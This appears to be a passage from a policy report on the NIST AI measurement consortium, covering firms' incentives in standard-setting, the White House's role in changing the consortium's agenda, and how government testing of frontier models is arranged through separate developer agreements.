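NIST has published other work on evaluation that readers could mistake for the consortium's. On 7 August it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), with comments open until 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a four-stage method that helps organisations build assessments around their own objectives. The framework's approach is close to the one in the TEVV outline, but there is no public evidence that the task group worked on the draft. The group would also barely have had time to start when the draft came out.

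On 24 November the government office CAISSI asked for comments on another draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift usually means the extra ability a person gains by using a model, for example to carry out a difficult laboratory procedure. The chemical and biological group works on a similar subject, but it is unclear whether any consortium members helped with the draft.

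The next version of the documentation draft may include more information about who has contributed. NIST has said it may acknowledge significant contributions in the final document, where it could name the Documentation Cards group or individual members.

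## What do firms want from AI measurement?

Most firms would gain from common formats and widely accepted tests. They have less reason to want a test that could delay the release of their own products. These incentives could lead firms to steer the consortium toward tools for making systems work together and checking that they meet standards. But some members sell tests and others buy AI, so firms do not agree on how strict a test should be. When members explained in 2024 why they were joining, firms mentioned standards about as often as non-profits did.

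### The argument for industry pull

The argument has three premises:

- Firms gain from shared formats and accepted tests.
- Firms gain less from tests that could delay a product or stop its release.
- Members that supply staff, data and models influence which work gets done.

If firms supply most of the resources, templates and common formats will probably advance faster than dangerous-capability evaluation. This could happen without firms coordinating or wanting to weaken safety work, as long as each firm assigns its engineers to the work that helps it most.

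Shared formats can bring large savings. In the late 1990s chipmakers were preparing to use larger silicon wafers, the discs on which they make chips. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) reports that the industry had used ten carrier systems for the previous size of wafer. Incompatible equipment had forced chipmakers to develop custom connections or limit their choice of suppliers. For the larger wafers, two consortia with a combined membership of more than 20 leading manufacturers agreed to accept only two carrier systems.

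The company selling the discharge-letter assistant has a similar problem if every hospital sends it a different questionnaire. With one accepted test and one template, it could do the work once and send everyone the same answers. A hospital that had never heard of the company might also be more willing to buy.

An accepted test may also limit the company's liability. If a patient sued over a wrong dose, the company could cite the test as evidence that it took reasonable care, though a court might disagree. The legal benefit is explicit in the European Union. As the European Commission explained to the EU's Ombudsman, the law presumes that a manufacturer complies if it follows a European standard that the Commission has reviewed and officially cited. NIST's voluntary documents do not create this presumption on their own.

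Dangerous-capability evaluation offers the company less benefit relative to its cost. Suppose the developer of the assistant's underlying model is about to release a new version, and a test for biological misuse would take six weeks. The developer would pay for the test and lose six weeks of sales, or several months if the test found a problem. Most of the benefit would go to people who will never buy the model. A documentation template costs much less and is unlikely to delay a release.

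### Why some firms want strict tests

Developers have their own reasons to want credible tests for severe dangers. A company whose model helped someone carry out an attack could lose customers and face lawsuits, and the attack might bring new regulation on the whole industry. A shared test would also make it harder for a careless competitor to gain an advantage by skipping safety work.

Frontier developers have publicly supported this kind of work through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member* describes the consortium's purpose as developing methods and standards for "measuring and assuring the safety of AI systems". In a separate statement to NIST, the forum said it looked forward to working on "safety-critical issues" in frontier AI.

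But a developer that wants a credible test may still prefer to run it itself, choose when to do so and decide what to do about a bad result. The premise about delay is therefore more convincing for tests that outsiders could use to hold up a release than for all research on dangerous capabilities.

Firms that buy AI have different interests from those that sell it. Ham and colleagues write that buyers usually want standards more than suppliers do, since suppliers would rather differentiate their products. Chip manufacturers, for example, led the effort to standardise the equipment they bought. A bank or hospital may likewise want AI companies to report error rates in the same way, while an AI company with a high error rate would prefer to advertise something else. Demand for common formats could therefore come largely from firms that want to hold AI developers to account.

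Companies that sell testing make more money when customers need more of it. In the statements NIST collected from members, Citadel AI promotes software for self-assessment and assessment by outsiders. Sonarsource, which sells tools for checking code, said that AI-written code "must be thoroughly scanned and reviewed before it is deployed". A rule requiring this would slow some of its customers and bring Sonarsource more business.

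These companies weaken the claim that firms dislike demanding tests, but they still have an incentive to favor conformity assessment. An auditor may earn more from a certificate that thousands of companies have to renew every year than from a difficult study of one frontier model. It would prefer a test strict enough that customers need help but routine enough for its staff to repeat.

If contributions shape the consortium's agenda, frontier developers and specialists such as METR could also use their scarce skills to push for more work on severe risks. Almost any large company can contribute to a documentation template, but few organisations can test whether an advanced model would help someone make a biological weapon.

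### What members said when they joined

NIST published 125 statements from members of the original consortium. Of these, 66 came from firms, 33 from universities, industry bodies and the state of California, and 26 from other non-profits.

The table shows how many of the firms and non-profits mentioned each of three subjects in their statements. A statement can appear in more than one row. The counts for standards exclude NIST's name, and the counts for trust exclude the word "trustworthy" because it was part of the consortium's official description.

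| Subject mentioned | Firms (66) | Other non-profits (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for AI | 19 (29%) | 8 (31%) |
| Trust or confidence in AI, or its adoption | 18 (27%) | 5 (19%) |
| Catastrophic harm, or the risks of the most advanced models | 1 (2%) | 4 (15%) |

Firms and non-profits mentioned standards at almost the same rate. Also counting mentions of guidelines, best practices, benchmarks and measurement would raise both figures and leave the non-profits slightly ahead. An interest in standards therefore barely distinguishes firms from non-profits, though the two may want different things from standards. Mastercard's chief executive hoped that "a common set of meaningful standards" would create trust in AI, while Data & Society wanted standards that would protect people's rights.

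Firms mentioned trust and adoption somewhat more often than non-profits did, but two more mentions by non-profits would have closed the gap. Some of the clearest commercial arguments came from outside these two groups or from statements published elsewhere. The trade association BSA looked forward to "interoperable techniques and metrics that build trust in AI". MeriTalk quoted the chief executive of stackArmor, a technology company, who wanted to help the federal government "accelerate use of AI capabilities" securely.

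Firms and non-profits differed most on severe risk. The only firm that clearly mentioned it was Intertrust, a security company, which warned of "societal breakdown". Imbue, which builds AI agents, came close when it asked for standards to govern agents before companies built them. Among the non-profits, Apollo Research, FAR AI and SaferAI referred to the risks or safety of the most advanced models, and SecureBio named the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

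The four non-profits that mentioned catastrophic dangers all specialise in severe risks. None of the 20 non-profits in other fields mentioned them, so the difference has more to do with an organisation's speciality than with whether it makes a profit. METR and the Center for AI Safety also work on such dangers, but neither named one. METR wrote about evaluation science, and the Center for AI Safety wrote about measuring and improving safety. A firm's failure to mention catastrophic dangers is therefore weak evidence that it didn't care about them.

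The statements also include none from OpenAI or Anthropic, two important member firms. The four frontier developers that contributed statements were Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Microsoft was the most specific about measurement, calling for advances in the science of measuring AI and for new cybersecurity practices. Google wanted to "align responsible AI practices globally", which would suit a company that sells the same products in many countries.

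The statements are reasonable evidence of whether firms openly wanted standards. They are weak evidence of whether firms opposed tests that might delay a product, because a company is unlikely to complain about safety tests at the launch of a safety consortium. Only Digimarc and MongoDB warned about "stifling innovation", and both also supported the consortium.

Firms' later comments on NIST's drafts are more useful because they concern specific proposals. The Frontier Model Forum welcomed the testing outline and industry supported common documentation, which fits the idea that firms value shared methods. SIIA asked NIST to label some practices for preventing misuse "aspirational". That label would make it easier for a developer to justify not following them, though the request was reasonable where nobody yet knew how to carry out the practice well.

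### Choosing subjects and writing first drafts

Members can influence the work before anyone designs a test, because one task group is to rank the gaps in the science of evaluation. Suppose a software company sends five people, who propose five ways to compare the speed and accuracy of AI summaries. A patients' charity sends one person, who proposes studying whether a hospital's AI assistant makes more mistakes about patients who speak little English. All six proposals may be good, but the ranking could depend on which members had time to write them.

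A member can have more influence by supplying the first draft. For example, a software company that already has an internal template for describing models can offer it to the group. This would save everyone work, and if the group accepted most of the template, the company would barely have to change its own procedures.

Some evidence of this comes from the European committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of corporate lobbying, draws on public documents, social media and interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told the group that companies offered their internal policies as material for drafts and that "those who already have a policy can set the frame."

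The committee does not publish its membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched online for people who claimed to be involved. It found 143:

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society organisations | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together accounted for 55 per cent of the people in the European sample. Firms make up a similar share of the NIST consortium's current members, 52 per cent, but that figure counts organisations rather than people. The European sample may also be unrepresentative if consultants are more likely than academics to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn.

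Counting people can show that one company has several employees taking part, which a list of organisations cannot. The search found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei. One anonymous expert described a meeting in which people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen employees of one company support each other from different national delegations.

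Filling seats is less useful in the NIST consortium, which has no national delegations and no known system of member votes. The stakes are also lower than in Europe, where a company that follows the European standards gains a legal presumption that it complies with the AI Act. Still, a company that sends several people to a NIST task group could dominate the discussion.

The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants preferred "best practice rather than enforceable requirements". This supports the idea that firms want standards that leave them room to decide, but he was giving his impression and did not say how many firms held that view. His committee also has to turn principles such as fairness into technical instructions, which would be difficult even if no company took part.

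The European Commission accepts that industry has a majority on the committee and says technical standards need industry's expertise. The Commission (2025) wrote to Corporate Europe Observatory that several of its officials were following the work to keep the standards aligned with the law's objectives. It later told the Ombudsman that seven officials had registered as observers and advisers. They comment on drafts but do not write them, and the Commission cannot dictate the technical content.

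NIST is in a stronger position because it chooses the consortium's subjects and its employees wrote the first full documentation draft. The European risk that most applies to NIST is therefore that its staff adopt a company's existing template because it is the most complete one available. If NIST published where the template came from and any alternatives its staff considered, outsiders could judge whether the choice was sensible.

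### Withholding what competitors could use

Firms can also change a consortium's work by keeping their most valuable knowledge to themselves. This happened at SEMATECH, a research consortium that American chipmakers founded in 1987. According to *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003), it had 14 member firms early on and a planned budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department.

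SEMATECH first planned for chipmakers to improve their manufacturing processes together. In its second year, it shifted toward projects with their equipment and materials suppliers. Ham and colleagues attribute the change mainly to members' reluctance to share the processes they relied on to compete. Every chipmaker could benefit from better equipment without telling its competitors how it made its chips.

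By 1990, SEMATECH had made strengthening suppliers its second overall objective, according to GAO, Congress's auditing agency. It also put considerable effort into performance standards for new equipment. *Collaborative R&D*, a review of joint research programmes in Issues in Science and Technology, describes this as closer to helping firms adopt technology than to creating it. The review found that most industry-led consortia supported research with a time horizon of only three to five years.

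The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that critics considered SEMATECH's new direction a failure, while many industry executives believed it was now on the right track. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, compared its history with programmes in Japan, Europe and elsewhere in the United States. They concluded that its original aims had proved hard to achieve, but that the more modest ones had produced "significant tangible results".

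Although three firms left in 1992, members' spending supports the favourable view. Flamm and Wang note that when federal funding ended in 1996, the remaining members chose to contribute more than before. These firms presumably thought the work was worth the money, but that doesn't show whether the public got good value. A case study of one consortium also can't show what would have happened if the government had insisted on the original plan.

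The reason SEMATECH changed course probably applies to AI too. Frontier developers compete with one another and may not want to reveal how they train a model or where its safeguards fail. They can agree on the headings of a documentation card without revealing either. A task group could drift from difficult tests toward templates because templates require developers to share fewer secrets, even if every developer wanted the tests to succeed.

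NIST can limit this problem in ways that would have been less useful at SEMATECH. A developer can give NIST confidential information without sharing it with other members, and NIST's own model-testing office can work with developers outside the consortium. SEMATECH's members paid about half the budget for research meant to improve their own manufacturing, so it was reasonable for the programme to follow their needs. NIST's consortium has a broader public purpose. If it dropped a test for biological misuse, the people who might suffer would have no part in the decision.

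NIST's traditional missions are measurement and standards, which may also help explain a turn toward standards. The review in Issues in Science and Technology examined a small group of CRADAs between companies and a nuclear weapons laboratory. It found that joint work was harder, and often less successful, in areas far from the laboratory's traditional missions. NIST's staff would probably find a testing standard easier to produce than an evaluation of biological weapons risk even if no company had joined.

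### Outlasting other participants

Some participants can keep arguing for longer than others. A software company may pay an engineer to attend every meeting for two years, while a patients' charity needs its only technical employee for other work. If members keep returning to the same disagreement, the charity may stop attending, and the company's wording could then prevail.

The best quantitative evidence on commercial interests and delay comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards the internet runs on. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) studied the IETF's work from 1993 to 2003, when companies became much more involved. He measured the private sector's share of participants in each committee and called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

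Simcoe needed to separate delays caused by disagreement from ordinary publishing delays. The IETF also publishes proposals that it does not endorse as standards, using the same publication process. He used these as a comparison group, assuming that people have less reason to fight over a document without official backing. If standards slowed down more than these documents as companies arrived, commercial conflict was a likely cause.

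Each one-percentage-point rise in private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time needed for a standard. The private sector's share grew by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies almost eight extra months for a typical standard.

His mathematical model explains why such delays can occur even when everyone wants a standard. Each member sponsors a proposal, and the member with the best one asks the others to accept it, perhaps in return for a concession such as cheaper access to a patent. Another member agrees if

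π(x, 0) + γb ≥ βV.

On the left, π(x, 0) is what that member gains from a rival's proposal of quality x, b is what the rival gives up by making the concession, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of b that reaches that member as a benefit. On the right, βV is the present value of continuing to negotiate. A member that expects a large profit if its own technology eventually wins has more reason to wait. If concessions compensate it inefficiently, the committee may keep negotiating after finding a proposal that would be best for members as a whole.

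Some delay is useful in this model because proposals improve over time. Delay becomes excessive only if participants fight over who benefits and concessions lose some of their value. This helps show which of the consortium's projects are most at risk of excessive delay. Companies have little reason to fight over whether a biological test gives repeatable results, but they may fight over a template if one version closely matches software they already sell.

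In the IETF study, companies slowed the work down because they wanted different technologies, which suggests that industry is not a single bloc. The study measured how long the work took, not how demanding the standards were, so it cannot show that commercial participation would make a safety test weaker. Slow progress could still favour companies that benefit from having no standard, but that is a different problem from a standard written to suit them.

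Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others. Simcoe suggests that these authors were less able or less willing to make concessions. A university researcher may have no patents to trade, or may refuse to accept a worse design for the sake of a deal.

His model assumes that each round of talks burdens every member equally. That is unlikely in the NIST consortium, where a small charity can spare staff for unpaid work less easily than Microsoft can.

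Holding out in a dispute should matter less inside the consortium than at the IETF, because NIST can settle the dispute itself. It matters more once a zero draft reaches a private standards committee, which has to find consensus. A charity that spent its budget helping NIST write the draft might then have to pay for another two years of meetings to defend the same wording.

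## Did firms or the government change the agenda?

The White House probably did most to change the consortium's agenda. NIST revised the consortium's purpose and vocabulary after presidential actions, sometimes copying their wording, while the share of members from business stayed about the same. NIST was already working on standards because of federal law, and a shortage of money and staff probably slowed the work. Firms may have influenced the White House directly, although the best-documented lobbying by AI companies supported funding the AI Safety Institute.

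### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations could account for the change, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | When the agenda should change | What the change should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | After firms gain members or do more of the work | More of what firms want, such as common formats and certificates |
| NIST's legal duties | When Congress changes the law | Standards work that continues under every president |
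| White House direction | After a new president or policy document | White House terms and priorities, in all of NIST's AI work |
| Scarce staff and money | After cuts, or when NIST doesn't get the funding it asked for | Less work overall, with cheap projects first |

More than one of these can be true. If NIST lost staff, for example, it would depend more on engineers from member firms, and those firms could gain influence even if no new ones joined.

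### Standards were already part of NIST's job

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that makes an exception must explain its reasons to the White House budget office.

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, wanted to buy the discharge-letter assistant and require a report on its errors. If a private standards body had already published a suitable format for the report, the department would normally have to use it. Otherwise the department would have to invent a format, and the next agency might invent a different one. A zero draft from NIST could help a standards body publish a format sooner.

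The 1995 act also amended the NIST Act, which sets out the agency's duties. NIST must coordinate the government's work on standards and conformity assessment with the private sector's, to remove unnecessary duplication and complexity. NIST would therefore have had a legal reason to work on both subjects even if no firm had joined the consortium.

Congress gave NIST more specific duties on AI in a section of the U.S. Code added by the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to statutory notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. The section directs NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and to develop best practices for documenting training datasets, including where the data came from and which groups of people it covers. The second duty is close to what the Documentation Cards group is now doing.

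NIST also planned standards work before it had chosen any members. In slides for a workshop where it invited letters of interest, NIST proposed that members "build the foundations and documentation for standards". The same list included common guidance on capability evaluation and red-teaming. The later task groups on testing standards and documentation therefore continue that plan but give it more prominence.

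The law explains much less about what NIST removed. NIST cited the 2020 section as part of its authority for the original consortium, and cited the same act when it announced the new scope in 2026. The act also directs NIST to support standards for testing AI for bias, which gives NIST a reason to keep asking for experts on fairness.

### What NIST cut from its call for expertise

The clearest record of the change is the list of fields in which NIST wants members to have expertise. The table compares the list in the November 2023 notice with the one on the application page, which NIST last updated on 20 October 2026.

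| November 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data and data documentation | Unchanged |
| AI metrology | Super intelligence metrology |
| AI governance | Super intelligence governance |
| AI safety | Removed |
| Trustworthy AI | Removed |
| Responsible AI | Removed |
| AI system design and development | Super intelligence system design and development |
| AI system deployment | Super intelligence system deployment |
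| AI red-teaming | Removed |
| Human-AI teaming and interaction | Removed |
| Testing, evaluation, validation and verification | Unchanged |
| Socio-technical methodologies | Removed |
| AI fairness | Removed |
| AI explainability and interpretability | Super intelligence explainability and interpretability |
| Workforce skills | Unchanged |
| Psychometrics | Unchanged |
| Economic analysis | Unchanged |
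| Not listed | Super intelligence security vulnerabilities |

The switch to "super intelligence" is the easiest change to explain, because it follows from President Trump's September order. MeriTalk quotes his reason for disliking the old term: "it's not artificial. It's very powerful". According to DNA India's *Trump renames AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, the order says the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the older terms where it can lawfully avoid them.

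Many people use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human. The order applies the new term to the same systems as before, so NIST has not started looking for experts on hypothetical machines of that kind. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

The removals also look like the government's work. NIST wrote the 2023 list before the consortium had any members and described the project as serving Biden's executive order. That order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, opens by warning that irresponsible use of AI could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation" and displace workers. Biden's priorities had helped put fairness and responsible AI on the list, and NIST removed them under his successor, who rejected those priorities.

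The only field NIST added to the list was security vulnerabilities. If firms had rewritten the list to serve their interests as usually understood, they would probably have added fields such as certification, conformity assessment or interoperability. The addition of security vulnerabilities could suit companies that sell security products, but national security is also a government priority.

The removal of red-teaming is harder to explain. Several members sell red-teaming, and the Trump administration still wants to know what malicious users can do with advanced models. NIST may have decided that the entries on testing and security vulnerabilities already covered it.

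NIST made similar cuts elsewhere. In 2023 it asked for models, data and products that would help make AI "safe and trustworthy" through its risk management framework. It now asks for the same contributions to support "super intelligence systems development" and does not mention the framework. The 2026 version of the consortium's aim also omits the original's specific reference to "the most advanced AI systems".

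In the 2023 notice, NIST gave four reasons for expanding its work on AI measurement: managing AI's risks, protecting "the public and our planet", reducing market uncertainties, and encouraging innovation. In the May 2026 announcement, NIST quoted its deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, using almost the same sentence, but with encouraging innovation as the only reason. Companies would probably have valued reducing market uncertainties most, since uncertainty about rules and tests makes products harder to sell, so an editor working for industry would have had little reason to cut it.

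### The revised agreement of 2025

NIST had started removing these terms more than a year before it announced the new scope. WIRED reported that the revised CRADA of March 2025 dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and that it asked for less "ideological bias" in AI.

Biometric Update also reported the deletions, and added that the previous agreement had strongly encouraged work on discrimination related to gender, race, age and economic inequality. But its report may be based on WIRED's, and NIST does not appear to have published the revised agreement.

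Even so, the report about deleted terms is very probably right, because NIST's current list leaves out all three. The wording members must use in public changed in the same direction. In 2023 the consortium's aim was the "development of trustworthy AI and its responsible use", while the statement NIST now prescribes refers to "innovative and secure development and use of AI".

There is less support for the request about ideological bias. Whitford (April 2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that Trump's directive on such bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners, which fits WIRED's report. But NIST's current application page and member FAQs do not include the phrase. NIST may have dropped it from the 2026 amendment, or it may remain in a part that outsiders cannot see.

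Fairness and ideological bias are different things. A fairness test might compare the assistant's error rates for patients of different ages or ethnic groups, while a test for ideological bias might check whether a model gives better arguments for one party's policies than for another's. NIST could have asked members to work on both, so the reported change was a choice about which kind of bias mattered.

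### How closely NIST followed the White House

Each of the main changes to the consortium came after a presidential order or plan.

| White House action | What NIST did next | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order on AI, 30 October 2023 | Published its call for members, 2 November 2023 | 3 days |
| Trump's order on AI leadership, 23 January 2025 | Sent members a revised agreement, early March 2025 | About 6 weeks |
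| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Announced the new name and scope, 29 May 2026 | About 10 months |
| Order on "super intelligence", 29 September 2026 | Had the new term on its application page by 20 October 2026 | 3 weeks |

Most of the consortium's first tasks came from Biden's Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025, and days later signed Executive Order 14179. The new order required officials to review agencies' actions under Biden's policy and to write a plan for US leadership in AI within 180 days. It also called for AI free of "ideological bias", and NIST reportedly revised the members' agreement about six weeks later.

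The AI Action Plan recommended that the consortium help establish a measurement science to "promote the development of AI", as FedScoop reported, and NIST's 2026 mission is almost identical. NIST acted more slowly on this recommendation than on the orders, but it was probably preparing the new call by 19 December 2025, when it created the web page for new applications.

The administration changed NIST's other work on AI in similar ways. It took "safety" out of the name of AISI, which has no members. The Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. If member firms had caused the consortium's changes from inside, similar changes elsewhere in the agency would be less likely.

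The White House presents all this as its own policy. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) credits Trump with eliminating Biden's AI policies and with issuing a July 2025 order to stop the federal government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas".

The new administration had political reasons to dislike the old vocabulary, some unrelated to helping large technology companies. In November 2024, Dean Ball wrote that many Republicans saw AI safety as "a progressive cultural cause" or "another effort at 'big tech censorship'" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, 2024). Ball was then a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and he later helped draft the Action Plan as a White House adviser. He also thought that a Republican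 government could do more focused work on major risks than a Democratic one. NIST's decision to restart the chemical and biological group while dropping fairness from its list fits that prediction.

Britain made a similar change at about the same time. Fortune (2025) reports that in February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or disinformation. NIST's consortium cannot have caused that, but the comparison does not rule out pressure from industry, because many of the same companies also lobby in London.

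NIST officials may have wanted some of the changes before the White House plan required them. Agencies often contribute to White House plans, and the recommendation on the consortium reuses NIST's 2023 language about "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics". Someone who knew NIST's documents well probably helped write it. NIST also describes the new scope as a step toward implementing its own technology strategy, which promises "close partnership with U.S. industry".

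### Money and staff

In March 2024, NIST asked Congress for an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, according to Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025). A year later, Congress extended the 2024 funding structure until the end of September 2025 instead of passing an ordinary budget, so NIST is unlikely to have received the full increase.

The agency then faced job cuts. In December 2024 it had about 3,400 employees, as well as roughly 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdoctoral researchers, Bloomberg Government reported. By March 2025 it was preparing to lay off 497 employees, according to reports cited by Biometric Update. That is about 15 per cent of the 3,400, but many of the planned cuts were in the programme that subsidises computer-chip manufacturing. These figures do not show how many people actually left or how many worked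 on AI.

The threat to AI staff was real, however. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported in February that employees of the AI Safety Institute were among those expecting to be fired. The institute's director had also recently left. People who expect to lose their jobs are unlikely to start a two-year project with hundreds of outside organisations. These conditions could explain part of the long silence between the December 2024 plenary and the relaunch, although a new administration's review of its predecessor's work could have caused a similar pause.

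Limited resources could also have affected which projects went ahead. NIST can produce a documentation template with a few employees and a lot of unpaid advice, but properly studying whether a model helps people do dangerous laboratory work requires biologists, secure facilities and months of testing. The chemical and biological group had the modest aim of sharing insights, as one would expect from an agency that could not pay for much more.

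But a small budget does not explain why NIST deleted "trustworthy AI" from a list of skills that members would provide for free. NIST could also still start new projects. When it announced that it would carry out Action Plan recommendations with "existing resources", it also described two new AI centres under an agreement with MITRE, a consortium member. One is for manufacturing productivity and the other for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. With limited money, NIST chose subjects that the administration had made national priorities.

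### Why membership explains so little

Firms and industry bodies made up 59 per cent of the consortium's members on both published lists, from February 2024 and October 2026. The agenda changed a great deal between those dates, so a rise in their share of the membership cannot be the cause.

The timing strengthens the case that changes in membership did not cause the change in agenda. NIST had closed the consortium to new members before the reported deletions of March 2025, so few organisations, if any, were joining at the time. Some of the advocacy groups now missing from the list may have left because the agenda changed.

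This argument has two weaknesses. First, the lists do not show who was doing the work, so firms could have become more active without becoming more numerous. Second, firms could gain influence without enlarging their majority if a more sympathetic government took charge. If they had wanted a different agenda since 2024, they might have had to wait for a government that would agree to it.

Their public statements give little sign that they wanted this. When the consortium began, Adobe told NIST that AI systems had to earn trust to be "commercially viable", and called for tools for building AI "safely, ethically and responsibly", the kind of work whose name NIST later removed. Companies had reasons to be polite at a government launch, but Adobe's argument was commercial, and a company that sells AI to cautious customers could sincerely believe it.

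### Lobbying outside the consortium

The best reply to the timing argument is that a large AI company doesn't need a consortium to influence the government, because it can go to Congress or the White House. If firms persuaded the White House to change NIST's direction, the change would still look like the White House's own decision, and the consortium's membership list wouldn't show the firms' influence.

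Industry had access to the administration. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was among the officials overseeing the Action Plan's development. Biometric Update reported criticism of possible conflicts of interest from his business activities, and noted that his temporary status exempted him from full public financial disclosure. DNA India reported that Trump had lunch with technology executives including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai on the day in September 2026 when he signed the order on super intelligence. Their companies include three of the consortium's frontier developers.

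Showing that firms changed the agenda requires evidence that they asked for the changes NIST made, as well as evidence of access. Most of the documented requests were for other things. In December 2024, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others were urging Congress to fund the AI Safety Institute and make it permanent, Bloomberg Government reported. Trump had by then won the election and promised to repeal Biden's order, so praising an institute with "safety" in its name was no longer an easy way to win favor with the incoming government.

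Early in 2025, technology trade associations also warned the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that cutting NIST would damage US leadership in AI, according to FedScoop's *NIST cuts would put US behind AI eightball*. Lutnick had praised NIST's AI experts at his confirmation hearing. In March, Anthropic's recommendations for the Action Plan included keeping the institute and building on its testing for national-security risks. One company's request does not represent the whole industry, but it suggests that Anthropic did not want NIST to do less work on dangerous capabilities.

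Firms could still have supported the institute out of self-interest. They may have hoped that a respected voluntary institute would make binding rules seem less necessary. They may also have preferred one federal testing office to different demands from each state. These motives would explain why companies defended NIST's budget, and would also give them a reason to want tests credible enough to satisfy lawmakers.

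The lobbying had mixed results. Axios reported in February 2025 that momentum for AI legislation and funding in Congress had abruptly stopped. But the institute survived under a new name and continued to work on national security, which was close to what Anthropic had requested. Firms may have helped bring this about, though the administration's own interest in security could have been enough without them.

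At least some senior staff at companies also disagreed with parts of the new policy. Biometric Update reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, condemned the administration's approach as a "witch hunt in academia". He was speaking about science policy in general, but his criticism suggests that the administration's campaign against ideological bias did not simply follow industry's demands.

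On this evidence, firms are more likely to have influenced the general preference for innovation and light regulation than the removal of fairness or responsible AI from NIST's documents. Firms had a clear interest in that preference, while the administration had its own political reasons for the removal. Evidence that a member company asked before July 2025 for the consortium to promote AI development would considerably strengthen the case that firms changed the agenda. If the company made that request in a letter to the White House, limiting the number of firms in the consortium could not have prevented its influence.

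## Where are dangerous capabilities tested?

NIST's testing office, known successively as AISI, CAISI and CAISSI, evaluates advanced models under separate agreements with the companies that build them. The consortium is not a party to those agreements. Its group on chemical and biological security discusses how to evaluate models but has no announced role in testing them. The consortium's mix of members therefore has little effect on whether a particular model gets tested. It could have more effect on the methods and definitions that testers use later, though no documented case is known.

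### Agreements with individual developers

AISI announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The companies would also work with the institute on ways to measure and reduce risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the agreements as not legally binding, so either company could presumably have stopped cooperating without breaking a contract.

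CAISI signed agreements with three more developers in May 2026 and renegotiated its first two to fit the AI Action Plan and instructions from the Commerce Secretary. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST does not appear to have announced an agreement with another developer since.

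| Announced | Partner | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after release |
| February 2025 | Scale AI, which sells data and testing services | Developing tests |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Testing before and after release, and research |
| May 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Renegotiated versions of the 2024 agreements |

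Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major US frontier developer was now taking part. But NIST's announcement does not mention Amazon or Meta, which also develop advanced models and belong to the consortium.

CAISI does not need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download. NIST reported that in April 2026 CAISI evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is Chinese.

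### What developers would not show their competitors

All five developers with agreements are also consortium members, but they have good reasons not to share unreleased models with the other members. A competitor that could use an unreleased model would learn its strengths and roughly when to expect its release.

The versions that CAISI tests can also be more dangerous than the public versions. According to NIST, developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Suppose testers want to know whether the model underlying the hospital's discharge-letter assistant could help someone make a biological weapon. If the ordinary version refuses to answer, they learn that its safeguards worked on those questions, but not what the model could do for a user who got around them. They can find that out by testing a version without safeguards, then test the ordinary version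 to see how well its safeguards hold. Even a developer with no competitors would want to keep the unprotected version within a small group.

The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a government group on AI and national security. The consortium could not easily do such testing. NIST may set up restricted groups within it for national-security research, but the consortium's rules would still bar those groups from evaluating commercial products.

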